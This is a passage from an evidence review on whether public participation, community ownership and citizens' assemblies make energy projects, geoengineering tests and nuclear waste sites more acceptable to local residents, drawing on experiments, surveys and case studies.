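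Researchers have found fairly consistently that people think a siting decision is fairer when the public takes part in it. They have found much less evidence that taking part makes people like the project or stop fighting it.

### Not in my backyard

Developers and politicians often dismiss local opponents as "nimbys", from "not in my backyard". In the strict sense, a nimby wants the country to have wind farms, but not near their own home. If most opponents were nimbys, there would be little reason to expect participation to help, since a hearing would only give selfish people a place to obstruct projects.

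Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett examined this explanation in *The "Social Gap" in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (2005). About 80 percent of the British public favoured wind power in polls, yet developers had built only about a quarter of the wind capacity they had contracts to build. Nimbys could explain the gap, but so could a minority who dislike all wind farms and attend planning hearings when most supporters don't. Many people also support wind power only on certain conditions, such as keeping turbines away from rare birds or a famous view, and would apply the same conditions anywhere in the country.

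Charles Warren and his colleagues found in 2005 that the people living nearest to some existing wind farms in Scotland and Ireland were the most favourable to them, though some of the unhappiest may have moved away. If selfishness were the main cause of opposition, the nearest residents should be the most opposed. Opposition also differs between places where the nuisance is the same. People interviewed by Mey and colleagues reported that solar farms meet more resistance in Baden-Württemberg than in neighbouring Bavaria, mainly because of worries about losing farmland. *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects* (Miguel, Robaina and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by critics of the "NIMBY" label, who argue that opponents often doubt whether the developer and the authorities are honest and competent. Participation might reduce those doubts.

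Some opponents really are nimbys, but that is a weak reason to ignore them, because people who stand to lose sleep or a view have a stake in the decision that gives them a claim to be heard.

### Attitudes, protests and lawsuits

"Opposition" can mean a poor opinion of a project, a protest, a lawsuit, a delay or a cancellation, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others. Residents can accept a wind farm without supporting it, for example. *Go slow to go fast?* (2025), a review of how permitting affects large solar projects, reports that opponents often use the permitting process to turn their opposition into legal action. Improving average local opinion would not necessarily prevent this, because one household can still sue when the others are content.

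Delay is a particularly poor measure of opposition because many projects run late for other reasons. In the BePart survey of 174 wind and solar projects, respondents reported a conflict at 30, and the conflict caused a delay at 57 percent of those. Respondents explained delays at 77 projects, citing official procedures such as permits at 77 percent of them and lawsuits or protests at 39 percent.

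Cancellation matters most to a developer and is the hardest outcome to study. A cancelled project often leaves no entry in a public register, and it may have been cancelled because the grid lacked the capacity to connect it rather than because of local opposition.

### The Groningen experiments

Psychologists at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands have run some of the few experiments on participation in energy projects. *Public participation in decision making, perceived procedural fairness and public acceptability* (Liu, Bouman and colleagues, 2020) reports three. In the first, the researchers asked people, most of them students, to imagine that an energy company was planning a wind park outside the city centre. Some read that the company would make all the decisions. Others read that a board would make them, with half its seats for the company and half for citizens, including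 "students like you". Everyone then rated how fair the decision-making was and how acceptable the wind park was, from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Citizens share the board | Company decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision-making | 4.27 | 3.05 |
| Acceptability of the wind park | 5.03 | 4.88 |

Sharing the board made the procedure seem much fairer but barely changed opinions of the wind park. The difference in opinion was 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

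This is puzzling, because people who thought the procedure was fair also tended to like the wind park. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the effect of participation into a part that runs through perceived fairness and a remainder. Participation raised perceived fairness by 1.22 points, and each extra point of perceived fairness went with 0.65 points more acceptability:

Effect through fairness: 1.22 × 0.65 ≈ 0.79

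Remaining effect: −0.65

Total: 0.79 − 0.65 = 0.14

Taken literally, the results mean that participation raised support for the wind park by making the decision look fair, but reduced it almost as much in some other way. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reduction may occur because people doubt whether ordinary citizens know enough to plan a wind farm, but they did not test this.

The Swedish experiments also left open a more mundane explanation. People may have judged the procedure fairer because they already liked wind parks, which would inflate the figure of 0.65. Since the total effect stays at 0.14, overestimating the effect through fairness makes the remainder more negative. If an extra point of fairness really added only about 0.11 points of acceptability, almost no remainder would be left to explain.

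Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 129 of the 222 recruits for giving the wrong answer when asked who could take part in the decision, and analysed only 90 people. Excluding so many people can make randomly assigned groups differ in ways that affect the results, although Liu and colleagues report the same pattern with the excluded people put back. More than half the recruits answered the question wrongly even though they had just read the answer, so procedure may not be what people notice first about a wind farm.

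In the other two experiments, students read about an energy-saving plan that would cause them real trouble. Their faculty would move lectures to buildings outside the city centre and hold them from 7 in the morning to 10 at night, and at weekends. All the students read that they could join the discussion, but some read that they could influence everything, including whether the move happened, and others that they could influence only details such as whether morning classes began at 7 or 8. In the second experiment, influence over the major questions raised perceived fairness by 1.32 points and acceptability by 0.67 points, on scales from −3 to 3.

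In the third experiment, the researchers described the same plan to new students and asked them to sign up for a meeting about it. Only 25 of the 129 students in the analysis signed up. Influence over the major questions again raised perceived fairness, by 0.86 points, but this time the plan was slightly less acceptable to students who had such influence (0.77 against 0.98, not a significant difference). Participation therefore raised perceived fairness in all three experiments but made the project more acceptable in only one.

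An earlier experiment, whose participants were not students, had more encouraging results. Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of trust and public participation on acceptability of renewable energy projects*, went door to door in Groningen and Zhangjiakou, China, and asked residents to rate a scenario about solar panels in their neighbourhood. Acceptability was higher when residents in the scenario could influence the number and location of the panels than when they could influence only the type and colour. It was lowest when they could influence only the type and colour and the scenario also said they had little trust in the company. But the average rating was about 2 on a scale with a maximum of 3, so there can have been few opponents to win over.

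If support rose with citizens' power, projects under citizen control, the top rung of Arnstein's ladder, would be the most popular. Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The more public influence, the better?* with 215 Dutch and 244 Chinese adults, who read about a wind project in their own area. In one version, residents and the energy company's experts decided together. In another, residents decided alone, and in a third they decided alone but could ask the experts for advice.

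People in both countries rated the procedure, the eventual decision and the wind project no more favourably under full control than under shared control. The Dutch respondents thought the mixed panel had more expertise than the residents' panel, even when the residents could consult the same experts. They apparently wanted someone competent to have a vote, even if that person worked for the developer. This doesn't weaken Arnstein's moral case, because she didn't justify citizen power by claiming it would make people more accepting. It does count against developers or officials using her ladder as a guide to winning approval.

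A pilot for the same study compared various degrees of influence with none. Students found the procedure more acceptable when they had some influence, but their opinions of the decision and the project did not differ significantly. Only 114 students were left in the analysis, so the pilot could have missed a modest effect.

### Judging a process by its result

Most research on real energy projects uses a weaker method. Researchers ask residents, after a project's outcome is known, how fair the process was and whether they support the result. Residents who rate the process as fairer tend to be more supportive, but this correlation does not show that fair procedures create support.

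But suppose a hundred residents attend hearings about a wind farm that 60 of them want and 40 oppose, and the authorities approve it. If people rate the hearings two points fairer when they get their way, a survey will show a strong link between perceived fairness and support, even though everyone attended the same hearings.

*Public acceptance of offshore wind power* (2012) covers people living near two proposed wind farms on the American east coast. In 2009, 57 percent of residents supported Cape Wind, off Massachusetts, and 80 percent supported Bluewater Wind, off Delaware. Statistical analysis suggested that satisfaction with the process and satisfaction with the outcome might reinforce each other or have a common cause, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which.

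In *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy*, Hankinson tested whether people judge a process by its outcome. In two preregistered surveys about siting wind turbines, he randomly varied whether people learned the outcome before judging the permitting process. They thought the process less fair and less legitimate when the state controlled it and the public had little input, whether or not they knew the outcome. So people care about the process itself and do not simply infer its fairness from the result.

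However, the process had only about half as much effect on perceived legitimacy as getting the preferred outcome. Hankinson concludes that surveys taken after a siting decision may largely reflect whether respondents got the outcome they wanted. His result is somewhat more favorable to procedure than those of the Swedish experiments on acceptance, but he measured whether people thought the process was fair and legitimate, not whether they would accept a turbine nearby.

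### Does owning a share help?

Some communities own all or part of their wind farm. The best-known example is Gigha, a small Scottish island whose residents bought it from its landlord in 2002 and soon afterwards put up three turbines, which earn income for the community. On the nearby Kintyre peninsula, commercial developers own the wind farms. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen surveyed both places for *Does Community Ownership Affect Public Attitudes to Wind Energy?* (2010) and found that people on Gigha were consistently more positive about wind power, though people on Kintyre were not generally hostile to it.

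Fabian David Musall and Onno Kuik made a similar comparison in the German state of Saxony in 2011. Residents of Zschadraß, where the community co-owned its turbines, viewed their local turbines and wind power in general more favourably than residents of Nossen, where a commercial company owned the turbines.

These comparisons are suggestive, but nobody assigned the turbines to the towns at random. A community that organises itself to build a wind farm probably liked the idea from the start, and people who have just pooled their money to buy an island are not typical neighbours. Researchers call this problem self-selection, and to get around it they would need to know what people in each place thought before anyone proposed a turbine. The projects differed too, since three turbines on Gigha change the view less than the larger wind farms on Kintyre.

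Denmark tried to extend the benefits of ownership by law. From 2009, anyone who built large wind turbines had to offer at least 20 percent of the shares to local people, beginning with those who lived within 4.5 kilometres. Developers had to make the offer whether or not the community was friendly, which removed one kind of self-selection, but residents still chose whether to buy, and someone who hates a wind farm is unlikely to invest in it. Katinka Johansen and Jens Emborg concluded in *Wind Farm Acceptance for Sale?* (2018) that the scheme had done little for local acceptance. Other researchers interviewed neighbours of Danish wind projects and found that some regarded such payments as bribes. Denmark abolished the scheme in 2020.

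People may not want shares. Marie Hyland and Valentin Bertsch surveyed a national sample in Ireland about ways to involve communities in energy projects and found that people generally preferred compensation to ownership. This is not very surprising, since a share costs money and may lose value, while compensation is free and doesn't depend on the wind. In Germany, Mey and colleagues heard a related complaint that investment offers mostly suit wealthier residents and can make a project seem less fair to everyone else.

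Ownership also makes the effect of participation hard to isolate, because it gives people both a say and money. The people of Gigha decided to build their turbines, and they also receive the profits. If they like their turbines more than their neighbours on Kintyre like theirs, the reason might be the say, the money or pride. Separating these effects would require comparing at least four groups of similar communities: one with both a say and a payment, one with only a say, one with only a payment, and one with neither. Paying citizens without giving them a say may well be good policy, but it doesn't involve them in the decision. German projects often do this. In the BePart survey, 37 percent gave citizens a financial stake, but only 14 percent let them influence features of the project such as the location of the turbines.

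### Counting the studies

*Barriers and benefits of public participation in energy transitions* (Radtke, 2025) reviewed 129 studies of wind farms, power lines, solar farms and a few other kinds of project. Most of the studies were from Germany, with others from Austria, Switzerland and elsewhere. Radtke classified 26 of them as finding a positive effect of participation, 21 a negative effect and 41 mixed effects. In the other 41, the effect was unclear or he could not identify one.

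Radtke also sorted the findings by how much influence the public had, and could place some studies at more than one level:

| What the public could do | Positive | Negative | Mixed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive information | 4 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Give opinions | 10 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| Help develop the project | 3 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Make the decision | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Merely informing people seems to work worst, with three negative findings for every positive one. Giving them real influence seems to work better, but only one study found that letting the public decide had a clearly positive effect, which is too little evidence to rely on.

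A count like this doesn't measure the size of any effect. It gives a survey of thousands and a handful of interviews the same weight, and only 13 of the studies were purely quantitative. The effects counted also include changes in trust, acceptance and the quality of planning, and one of these can improve without the others. Still, if participation reliably increased support, a search through 129 studies should have found more than 26 clear successes.

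Radtke suggests that the findings are so mixed because a good process does not necessarily produce acceptance, even though a bad one may provoke opposition. People may regard a proper hearing as the least they are owed and still reject a project that they think will ruin their area. In one study he reviewed, features of the project itself, such as its effects on the landscape and local incomes, mattered more than the design of the participation.

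More recent surveys have not settled the matter. Miguel and colleagues surveyed 300 residents of central Portugal, in places with wind farms, solar farms or neither, but their comparison of people who had and had not taken part in a public consultation rests on only 32 residents. Ten of the 12 participants felt that the developers had considered their concerns, as did 13 of the 20 non-participants. In the statistical models, some of which included even fewer people, participation had no significant effect on acceptance or on the harm that people saw in the projects.

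The abstract nevertheless reports that participation "consistently aligns with more positive fairness perceptions". The article also says that none of the non-participants thought the community's benefits were fairly shared, but its table shows that 9 of the 13 who answered did. The Portuguese data are too limited to support a conclusion either way about participation.

### Which came first, the conflict or the participation?

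The BePart project is the most ambitious attempt so far to measure the effects of participation across a whole country. Mey and colleagues drew a random sample from Germany's official register of energy installations and its lists of planned power lines. They received usable answers from the developers of 174 wind and solar projects and 15 grid projects, questioned municipal officials, and interviewed 57 people about 27 of the projects.

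Projects with conflicts had more participation. They were more likely to have offered citizens a financial stake and to have used demanding forms of communication, such as repeated public meetings. This doesn't show that participation causes conflict, because conflict may instead lead to more participation.

The interviews suggest that developers often introduced financial participation only after a conflict had begun, as happened in well over half of the cases examined. One wind developer in Lower Saxony described offering the same kind of payment contract to several municipalities. Two had signed long ago, but the council that opposed the project still refused. In five projects, a financial stake was planned from the beginning and conflicts broke out anyway, sometimes because people had had bad experiences with earlier projects nearby.

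If developers turn to participation when they are already in trouble, a simple comparison will make it look less useful than it is, but we still don't know how useful it is. *Public Participation Is Not Holding Back the Energy Transition* (2025), a summary by RIFS, the institute that led the project, says more confidently that participation "helps resolve conflicts and build acceptance". Some of the people interviewed believed this, but the survey cannot show it, and according to the full report, cause and effect are hard to separate afterwards.

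The evidence on speed is better, and it counts against the common complaint that consulting people takes too long. Just under half of the wind and solar projects finished late, and about as many finished on time. None of the forms of participation had a significant effect on how many months a project took. Developers who had communicated intensively were more likely to report keeping to their schedule, and only eight of them blamed a delay on communication or participation.

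There was one exception. When citizens could influence features of the project, the chance that it finished on time fell by about 30 percentage points. Only about 25 projects allowed this, so the estimate is rough, but it makes sense because moving an access road or removing a turbine means redrawing the plans. Conflict is probably not the explanation, since these projects did not have unusually many conflicts. Public meetings appear to cause little delay as long as nobody at them can change anything, but a residents' group could fairly say that participation is meant to let people change the project, even if that takes longer.

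Region also mattered. Compared with northern Germany, conflict was 38 percentage points more likely in the east and 20 points more likely in the west. In North Frisia, on the Danish border, citizens commonly invest in wind farms, which one operator there attributed to a long tradition of cooperation. A developer copied the Frisian investment scheme in Saxony-Anhalt but could not reproduce that tradition, and interviewees there described more resistance and more suspicion of change.

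The BePart sample has gaps that could bias the results in either direction. Only 13 percent of the wind and solar developers answered, and only six of the 57 interviews were with citizens. The register also omits projects that developers abandoned early. If a developer saves an unpopular project by negotiating with the neighbours, the data record a participatory project with a conflict, but if the developer gives up early, they record nothing. This makes participation look worse than it is. But projects that neighbours stop early with the help of an open process are also missing, which makes participation look less harmful to developers than it is.

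### Solar farms in the United States

Missing projects are also a problem in the largest recent study of conflict over solar power, which left out any that never began operating. Juniper Katz and colleagues examined 686 large American solar facilities that began operating between January 2022 and November 2023. They scored each one by how much attention it received in the news and on social media and whether the coverage used words such as "lawsuit" or "protest". According to UMass Amherst's *Despite Headlines, America's Solar Boom Isn't Sparking Constant Backlash*, 56 percent had little or no conflict and 19 percent had a lot.

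The study includes only facilities that were built, so it leaves out projects that opponents defeated. It may also miss disputes in counties that no longer have a newspaper. The figures are good evidence that a solar farm can usually be built without a public fight, but they do not show how often opponents stop a project.

The finding most relevant to participation is that conflict was lower where a state agency issued the permits than where local authorities did, alone or together with the state. This is surprising because Hankinson's respondents thought state control was less fair. Local control may produce more visible conflict because opponents have some hope of winning when they can attend a county board's meetings and vote out its members. They may resent a distant state agency but see no point in fighting it. States that issue their own permits may also differ in other ways, such as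 having more empty land. Katz warns against concluding that state permitting is better, and low conflict is a poor measure of democratic quality because there is also little conflict when people have no means of objecting.

Surveys of developers provide information about projects that failed. In 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 123 people who worked on permits and community relations for large American wind and solar projects. Its *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* states that they worked for 62 companies and that the response rate was 19.2 percent. According to Utility Dive, respondents said that about half of projects are significantly delayed and that developers cancel at least 30 percent.

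Most developers nevertheless preferred to involve the public late. Utility Dive reports that 67 percent of wind developers and 78 percent of solar developers favoured a "decide-announce-defend" approach, in which the company tells the public about its plans only after it has secured enough land to go ahead. One reason was that they expected thorough engagement to take longer, which the German results on communication do not support.

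The developers' own experience seems to count against their preference. PV Tech's *The solar backlash and how developers are responding* reports that most residents did not know about the plans until late in development in 22 percent of cancelled projects, compared with 1 percent of successful ones. Secrecy may well have angered people, but developers might also keep quiet where they already expect a hostile reception, or remember a failed project's public relations as worse than they were. Even if secrecy caused every late-notice cancellation, the other 78 percent of cancellations would need another explanation.

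Research still lacks a field experiment in which developers randomly choose which communities to involve early and researchers follow every project, including those that fail. In May 2026, the American solar industry's trade association, SEIA, acknowledged in its announcement *Testing Approaches to Community Engagement for Large-Scale Solar* that there was little hard data on which practices win support. Researchers working with the industry were planning experiments to find out.

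## What happens when citizens are left out, or consulted and then ignored?

A company that expects its neighbours to object can keep quiet until its plans are final, or it can ask for their views and then build what it always intended to build. The theory of procedural fairness suggests that asking should still do some good, because people value being heard even when they can't change the result, as Lind, Kanfer and Earley found. But in other experiments, people who gave their views and didn't get their way ended up angrier than people who were never asked.

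### How an invitation can backfire

The usual explanation is that an invitation raises people's hopes of getting what they want, so they look for signs that their opinions had some influence. If they find none, they conclude that the organiser never meant to listen, and they feel insulted by an invitation they had taken as a sign of respect.

*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) tested whether a chance to speak raises people's hopes. In the study, 129 American students spent five minutes listing uses for a cardboard box, with $5 promised to the more creative half. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win, while others had to write about their hometown. Before the results were announced, the students who had made their case were more confident of winning than the others, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The chance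 to speak could not have improved everyone's odds, because half the students had to lose whatever they wrote.

People often forget that their rivals have the same advantages they do. In an earlier study that Hildreth and colleagues cite, students gave themselves a 70 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on television sitcoms, but only 6 percent if the quiz was about plants of the Amazon. Similarly, both sides at a public hearing may leave thinking they have won.

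Robert Folger and his colleagues reported in 1979 that having a say can make losing worse, which they called the frustration effect. People in their experiments worked for a reward that someone else divided unfairly, and some could first say how they thought it should be divided. Having a say generally made the outcome easier to accept. But when people learned that a fellow worker also considered it unfair, those who had spoken were more dissatisfied than those who had not. In a local dispute over a wind farm, people will likewise hear from many neighbours who consider the decision unfair.

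*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a starker experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in which one person divided $20 and always kept $17. Participants believed he had been chosen at random, but he was working with the researchers. Those who could say something to him before he decided thought he was less fair, and were less satisfied with their $3, than those who could not.

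The decision-maker's motives may explain why this result differs from that of Lind, Kanfer and Earley. A man who keeps $17 has an obvious reason to ignore what others tell him, while an authority with no personal stake may have listened and disagreed. If motives do explain the difference, a company that profits from its own decision should worry more about the frustration effect than a planning inspector.

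Organisational psychologists use the term "pseudo-voice" for inviting opinions without intending to consider them. In a survey of 137 employees of a Dutch care organisation, opportunities to speak did less to encourage people to speak up if they thought their manager disregarded what staff said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams, though a single survey can't show which came first. In *It matters to be heard*, Ter Mors and Van Leeuwen (2023) studied the quality of such opportunities in energy projects, using scenarios about carbon capture for 395 Dutch citizens and onshore wind for 240 British citizens. According to an article on pseudo-voice from Universiteit Leiden (2023), acknowledging residents' views is not enough for participation to do any good.

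Asking for people's views with no intention of considering them, known as pseudo-voice, does harm only if people notice it. But it is hard to hide in a long public dispute, because residents can compare what they asked for with what the company built.

### Is an ignored assembly worse than none?

Most people never attend a hearing or a citizens' assembly and only read about one in the news. Two survey experiments have tested how they react when a government rejects an assembly's advice, and the results differed.

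Van Dijk and Lefevere surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in the summer of 2020. Respondents ranked eight transport measures, such as bicycle lanes, and then read invented newspaper articles. In some versions, fifty citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures for the regional government to fund with an extra €10 million, and the government followed both recommendations, one or neither. In the other versions, the government decided without citizens.

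Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Respondents then read that either parliament or voters in a referendum had decided against their view. A third read that no citizens' assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had recommended the policy they wanted but been overruled, and a third that an assembly had also opposed their view.

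The table shows how each kind of assembly changed people's ratings compared with no assembly, as a percentage of the length of the rating scale.

| | Belgium | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: fairness of the process | +11 | +10 |
| Advice followed: acceptance of the decision | +8 | +6 |
| Advice rejected: fairness of the process | −11 | +5 |
| Advice rejected: acceptance of the decision | −9 | +1 (not significant) |

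In Belgium, holding an assembly and ignoring its advice was worse than holding none. In Ireland, an ignored assembly did no harm and made the process seem slightly fairer, although that gain was no longer significant when parliament alone made the final decision. An assembly whose advice the government followed helped about equally in both countries.

The studies' designs may explain the difference. Germann and colleagues told all their respondents beforehand that the issue could go to an assembly, so the comparison group knew that somebody had decided not to hold one. This may have lowered their ratings and made an ignored assembly look better by comparison. The ignored Irish assembly also always agreed with the respondent, who could at least feel that somebody had made the case. In Belgium, the researchers picked the panel's recommendations at random, whatever the respondent wanted. The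 government that rejected them had also set up the panel, which makes it easier to suspect that the government was never sincere.

In an Irish study, respondents reacted about the same way whether parliament or a referendum had overruled the assembly. This fits poorly with the theory that people react because they feel insulted. Politicians who ignore an assembly may be showing contempt for citizens, but it is harder to say that of a majority of voters. Perhaps people on the losing side mostly mind that a body they trusted had no effect.

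Van Dijk and Lefevere also found that following only one of the panel's two recommendations lowered people's ratings slightly compared with holding no panel, by 0.15 to 0.32 points on seven-point scales. They had not planned this comparison as a formal test, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, it matters more than the one for complete rejection, because governments rarely reject every recommendation. In a survey of 55 minipublics by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. But the result may not apply to assemblies that make many proposals, since a government that accepts 60 out of 100 may look more generous than one that accepts one out of two.

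An assembly can also please or disappoint only the people who notice it. Minutes after reading the Irish story, 22 percent of respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had taken part. In real life, far fewer people will follow what happens to an assembly's advice, which limits both the benefit and the damage. No experiment has yet tested what happens if a government ignores one assembly after another, which even inattentive people might start to notice.

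A newer experiment suggests that citizens' assemblies are not especially good at reconciling people to decisions they dislike. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared assemblies with five other sources of advice, using 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. People saw decisions as more legitimate with advice from an assembly than with no outside advice, but experts and written consultations helped more. Advice improved legitimacy most among people who disliked the decision, but it did not make them more willing to accept it.

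Governments could avoid some of the disappointment by saying in advance what they will do with the advice and, if they reject it, explaining why. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions, requires authorities to take "due account" of what the public says and to publish reasons for their decision. Armeni (2023), in *Can we build public acceptance of socio-ecological transitions through citizens' deliberation?*, notes that the treaty does not define "due account", and argues that in practice officials tend to give more weight to industry and to existing technical goals than to objections from lay people. Armeni also thinks that opposition can grow if the law does not formally recognise assemblies and their conclusions. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and researchers still need to test how far a good explanation can make up for rejecting the public's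 advice.

### GM Nation?

In Britain, people could not agree on what the public had said in a national debate about genetically modified (GM) crops. The government sponsored the debate, called "GM Nation?", in June and July 2003 to consider whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Anyone could take part. The organisers estimated that there were about 675 meetings, and some 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and about 86 percent were unhappy at the idea of eating GM food.

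Supporters of GM crops objected that campaigners had filled the meetings. The organisers had foreseen this and recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue, who met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM, and met again. They started out less hostile and much less certain than the volunteers. By the second meeting they were more worried about the risks, although they also saw more potential benefits, for example in medicine. The debate's steering board concluded that people's concerns grow as they engage with GM. If so, the rest of the public would move towards the volunteers' views as it engaged with the issue.

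A team of independent evaluators, including Tom Horlick-Jones and Nick Pidgeon, was more cautious. Soon after the debate, they had a polling company survey about 1,360 people. Only 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and most of the others were neutral. The volunteers had clearly been more hostile than the public, but most of the public did not support GM food either.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The survey shows what the public thought in 2003, when most people had hardly considered GM crops. The steering board wanted to know what people would think after considering them, and the 77 recruits provided the right kind of evidence. But 77 is a small number, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had not done the two weeks of study. The open meetings could not be used to settle either question, though they showed what the most concerned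 citizens objected to and how strongly.

In March 2004 the government announced that it would decide on GM crops case by case. It refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape because trials had shown harm to wildlife, and agreed in principle to one variety of maize, subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got an outcome they could accept, but had little reason to credit the debate for it. Many participants had suspected from the beginning that ministers had already decided.

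### The French climate convention

The French government made a much more definite promise. In late 2018, the yellow vest protests forced it to abandon a fuel tax rise. President Emmanuel Macron then announced an assembly of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. In April 2019 he promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

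The Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted all but three, refusing a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries and parliament then began to rewrite the rest. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law parliament passed in August 2021 lowered the threshold to two and a half. The government also abandoned a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

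The political scientist Dimitri Courant, cited by Germann and colleagues, found that the government rejected 53 percent of the proposals and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 percent. That leaves about one in ten adopted as the citizens wrote them. Ministers gave a more favourable account because they counted modified measures as carried out.

Macron defended himself in December 2020 by saying that the work of 150 citizens was not the Bible or the Koran. This was reasonable, since nobody had elected them and a parliament that passed their proposals unread would be neglecting its job. But that was a reason not to make the promise, and the members spent nine months working on the assumption that he meant it.

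They reacted much as the frustration effect predicts. At their last session, in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals. However, they gave more than 7 out of 10 when asked whether citizens' conventions could improve French democracy, so they seem to have blamed the government rather than the method. Tens of thousands of people marched that spring for a stronger climate law, though some of them might have marched even without the convention. When the government convened another assembly in late 2022, on assisted dying, it did not repeat the promise.

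### Tests that nobody was asked about

Researchers in solar geoengineering, the reflection of some sunlight into space to cool the earth, have had trouble because they started without asking citizens. A Harvard University project called SCoPEx planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021. The first flight would only test the equipment. On a later flight, the balloon would release up to two kilograms of mineral dust, such as chalk, about twenty kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved.

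In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and three Swedish environmental organisations wrote to the project's advisory committee. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public, and argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew in March. On 31 March the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had engaged with people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having flown the balloon.

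In April of that year, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to test whether their machine could make particles of the right size to brighten clouds. According to *The New York Times*, they had kept the plan quiet because they feared critics would try to stop it. City officials said nobody had told them about the experiment and ordered a halt in May. The city's own consultants found no measurable health risk to people nearby, but in June the council voted unanimously to refuse permission.

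Secrecy did not help the Alameda researchers. The council members had complained about it, and people who learn of an experiment from a newspaper are unlikely to trust assurances that it is safe. But the researchers were right to fear critics, and announcing the experiment earlier might only have gotten it refused sooner.

### Engagement as a way to block research

Some supporters of geoengineering research think that demands for engagement have become a way to stop it. A balloon that releases two kilograms of chalk dust does practically nothing to the people below, whereas large-scale use of the technology would affect everyone on earth. If opponents treat the small test as a step towards large-scale use, they can demand the world's consent before the test, and there will always be another group that nobody has consulted. This is the boundary problem again, and it gives opponents something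 close to a veto without their having to argue that they should have one. Without research, societies may one day have to decide about geoengineering in an emergency, knowing very little about it.

Opponents reply with Collingridge's argument that a technology becomes harder to stop as it develops, so research is not a neutral first step. This is a serious objection, but it does not show that every test needs the same consent as full use. A test too small to cause harm could reasonably need much less.

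The loudest opponents may also hold different views from the public, as they did in the GM Nation? debate. In 2011, a British geoengineering project called SPICE planned a test that would pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. Campaigners demanded its cancellation, and the test never took place, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. Pidgeon and his colleagues had separately invited ordinary people to discuss the plan in small groups. Nearly all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although few were comfortable with geoengineering itself. In a survey of about 30,000 people in 30 countries, published in 2024, Chad Baum, Sean Low and Benjamin Sovacool found that people in poorer countries were generally more favourable to such technologies than people in richer ones. Campaigners who claim to speak for the poor should take this into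 account.

But the Saami Council spoke for an Indigenous people who say they have a right to decide what happens on their land, and it did not claim to represent world opinion. A favourable poll in Stockholm would not settle whether they have that right. The charge of stalling also fits the Council badly, because in June 2021 it and more than thirty other Indigenous organisations openly asked Harvard to abandon the project. Further consultation would probably not have changed the Council's mind, though it might have led the researchers to choose a different site or drop the idea sooner.

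One way to tell whether a demand for engagement is sincere is to ask the objectors beforehand which process would satisfy them, and whether they would accept the project if that process approved it. Objectors who keep adding conditions after each one is met are probably trying to block the project. The researchers should also have to say what they could hear that would make them change or cancel the test. If nothing would, they are offering pseudo-voice, and opponents are right to treat it that way.

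Researchers could also give a random sample of residents the same information as the people who come to meetings, and compare the two groups' answers. If the sample is much less hostile to the test, the meetings are a poor guide to what the community thinks. To find out whether secrecy itself creates opposition, researchers could randomly choose some towns to notify early, with a real chance to change the plan, and notify the others only when the permit application becomes public. If the towns notified early refuse just as often, they object to the technology itself, and involving residents earlier would not have prevented the refusals.

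## What happens when citizens have the power to refuse?

If a community has a veto, nobody can ask for its views and then ignore them. So if participation wins acceptance, it should do so most often where citizens can refuse, because they have the least reason to suspect that the consultation is a sham. Several communities with this power eventually agreed to take nuclear waste. But voters mostly said no when asked about a reactor, genetically modified crops and AI data centres.

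### Nuclear waste by consent

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it deep underground. Disputes over where to bury it are among the hardest to resolve, according to *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition* (O'Hare, 2011), a report for a commission that advised the US government.

Sweden began its search for a nuclear waste site by sending out crews to drill for suitable rock, and they kept meeting protesters. At Kynnefjäll, a hill in the west of the country, residents stood guard for almost twenty years to keep the drills out. In 1992 SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear utilities, wrote to every municipality to ask for volunteers instead. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, let it carry out preliminary studies and then held referendums on whether to continue. About 71 percent voted against continuing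 in Storuman in 1995 and about 54 percent in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both municipalities.

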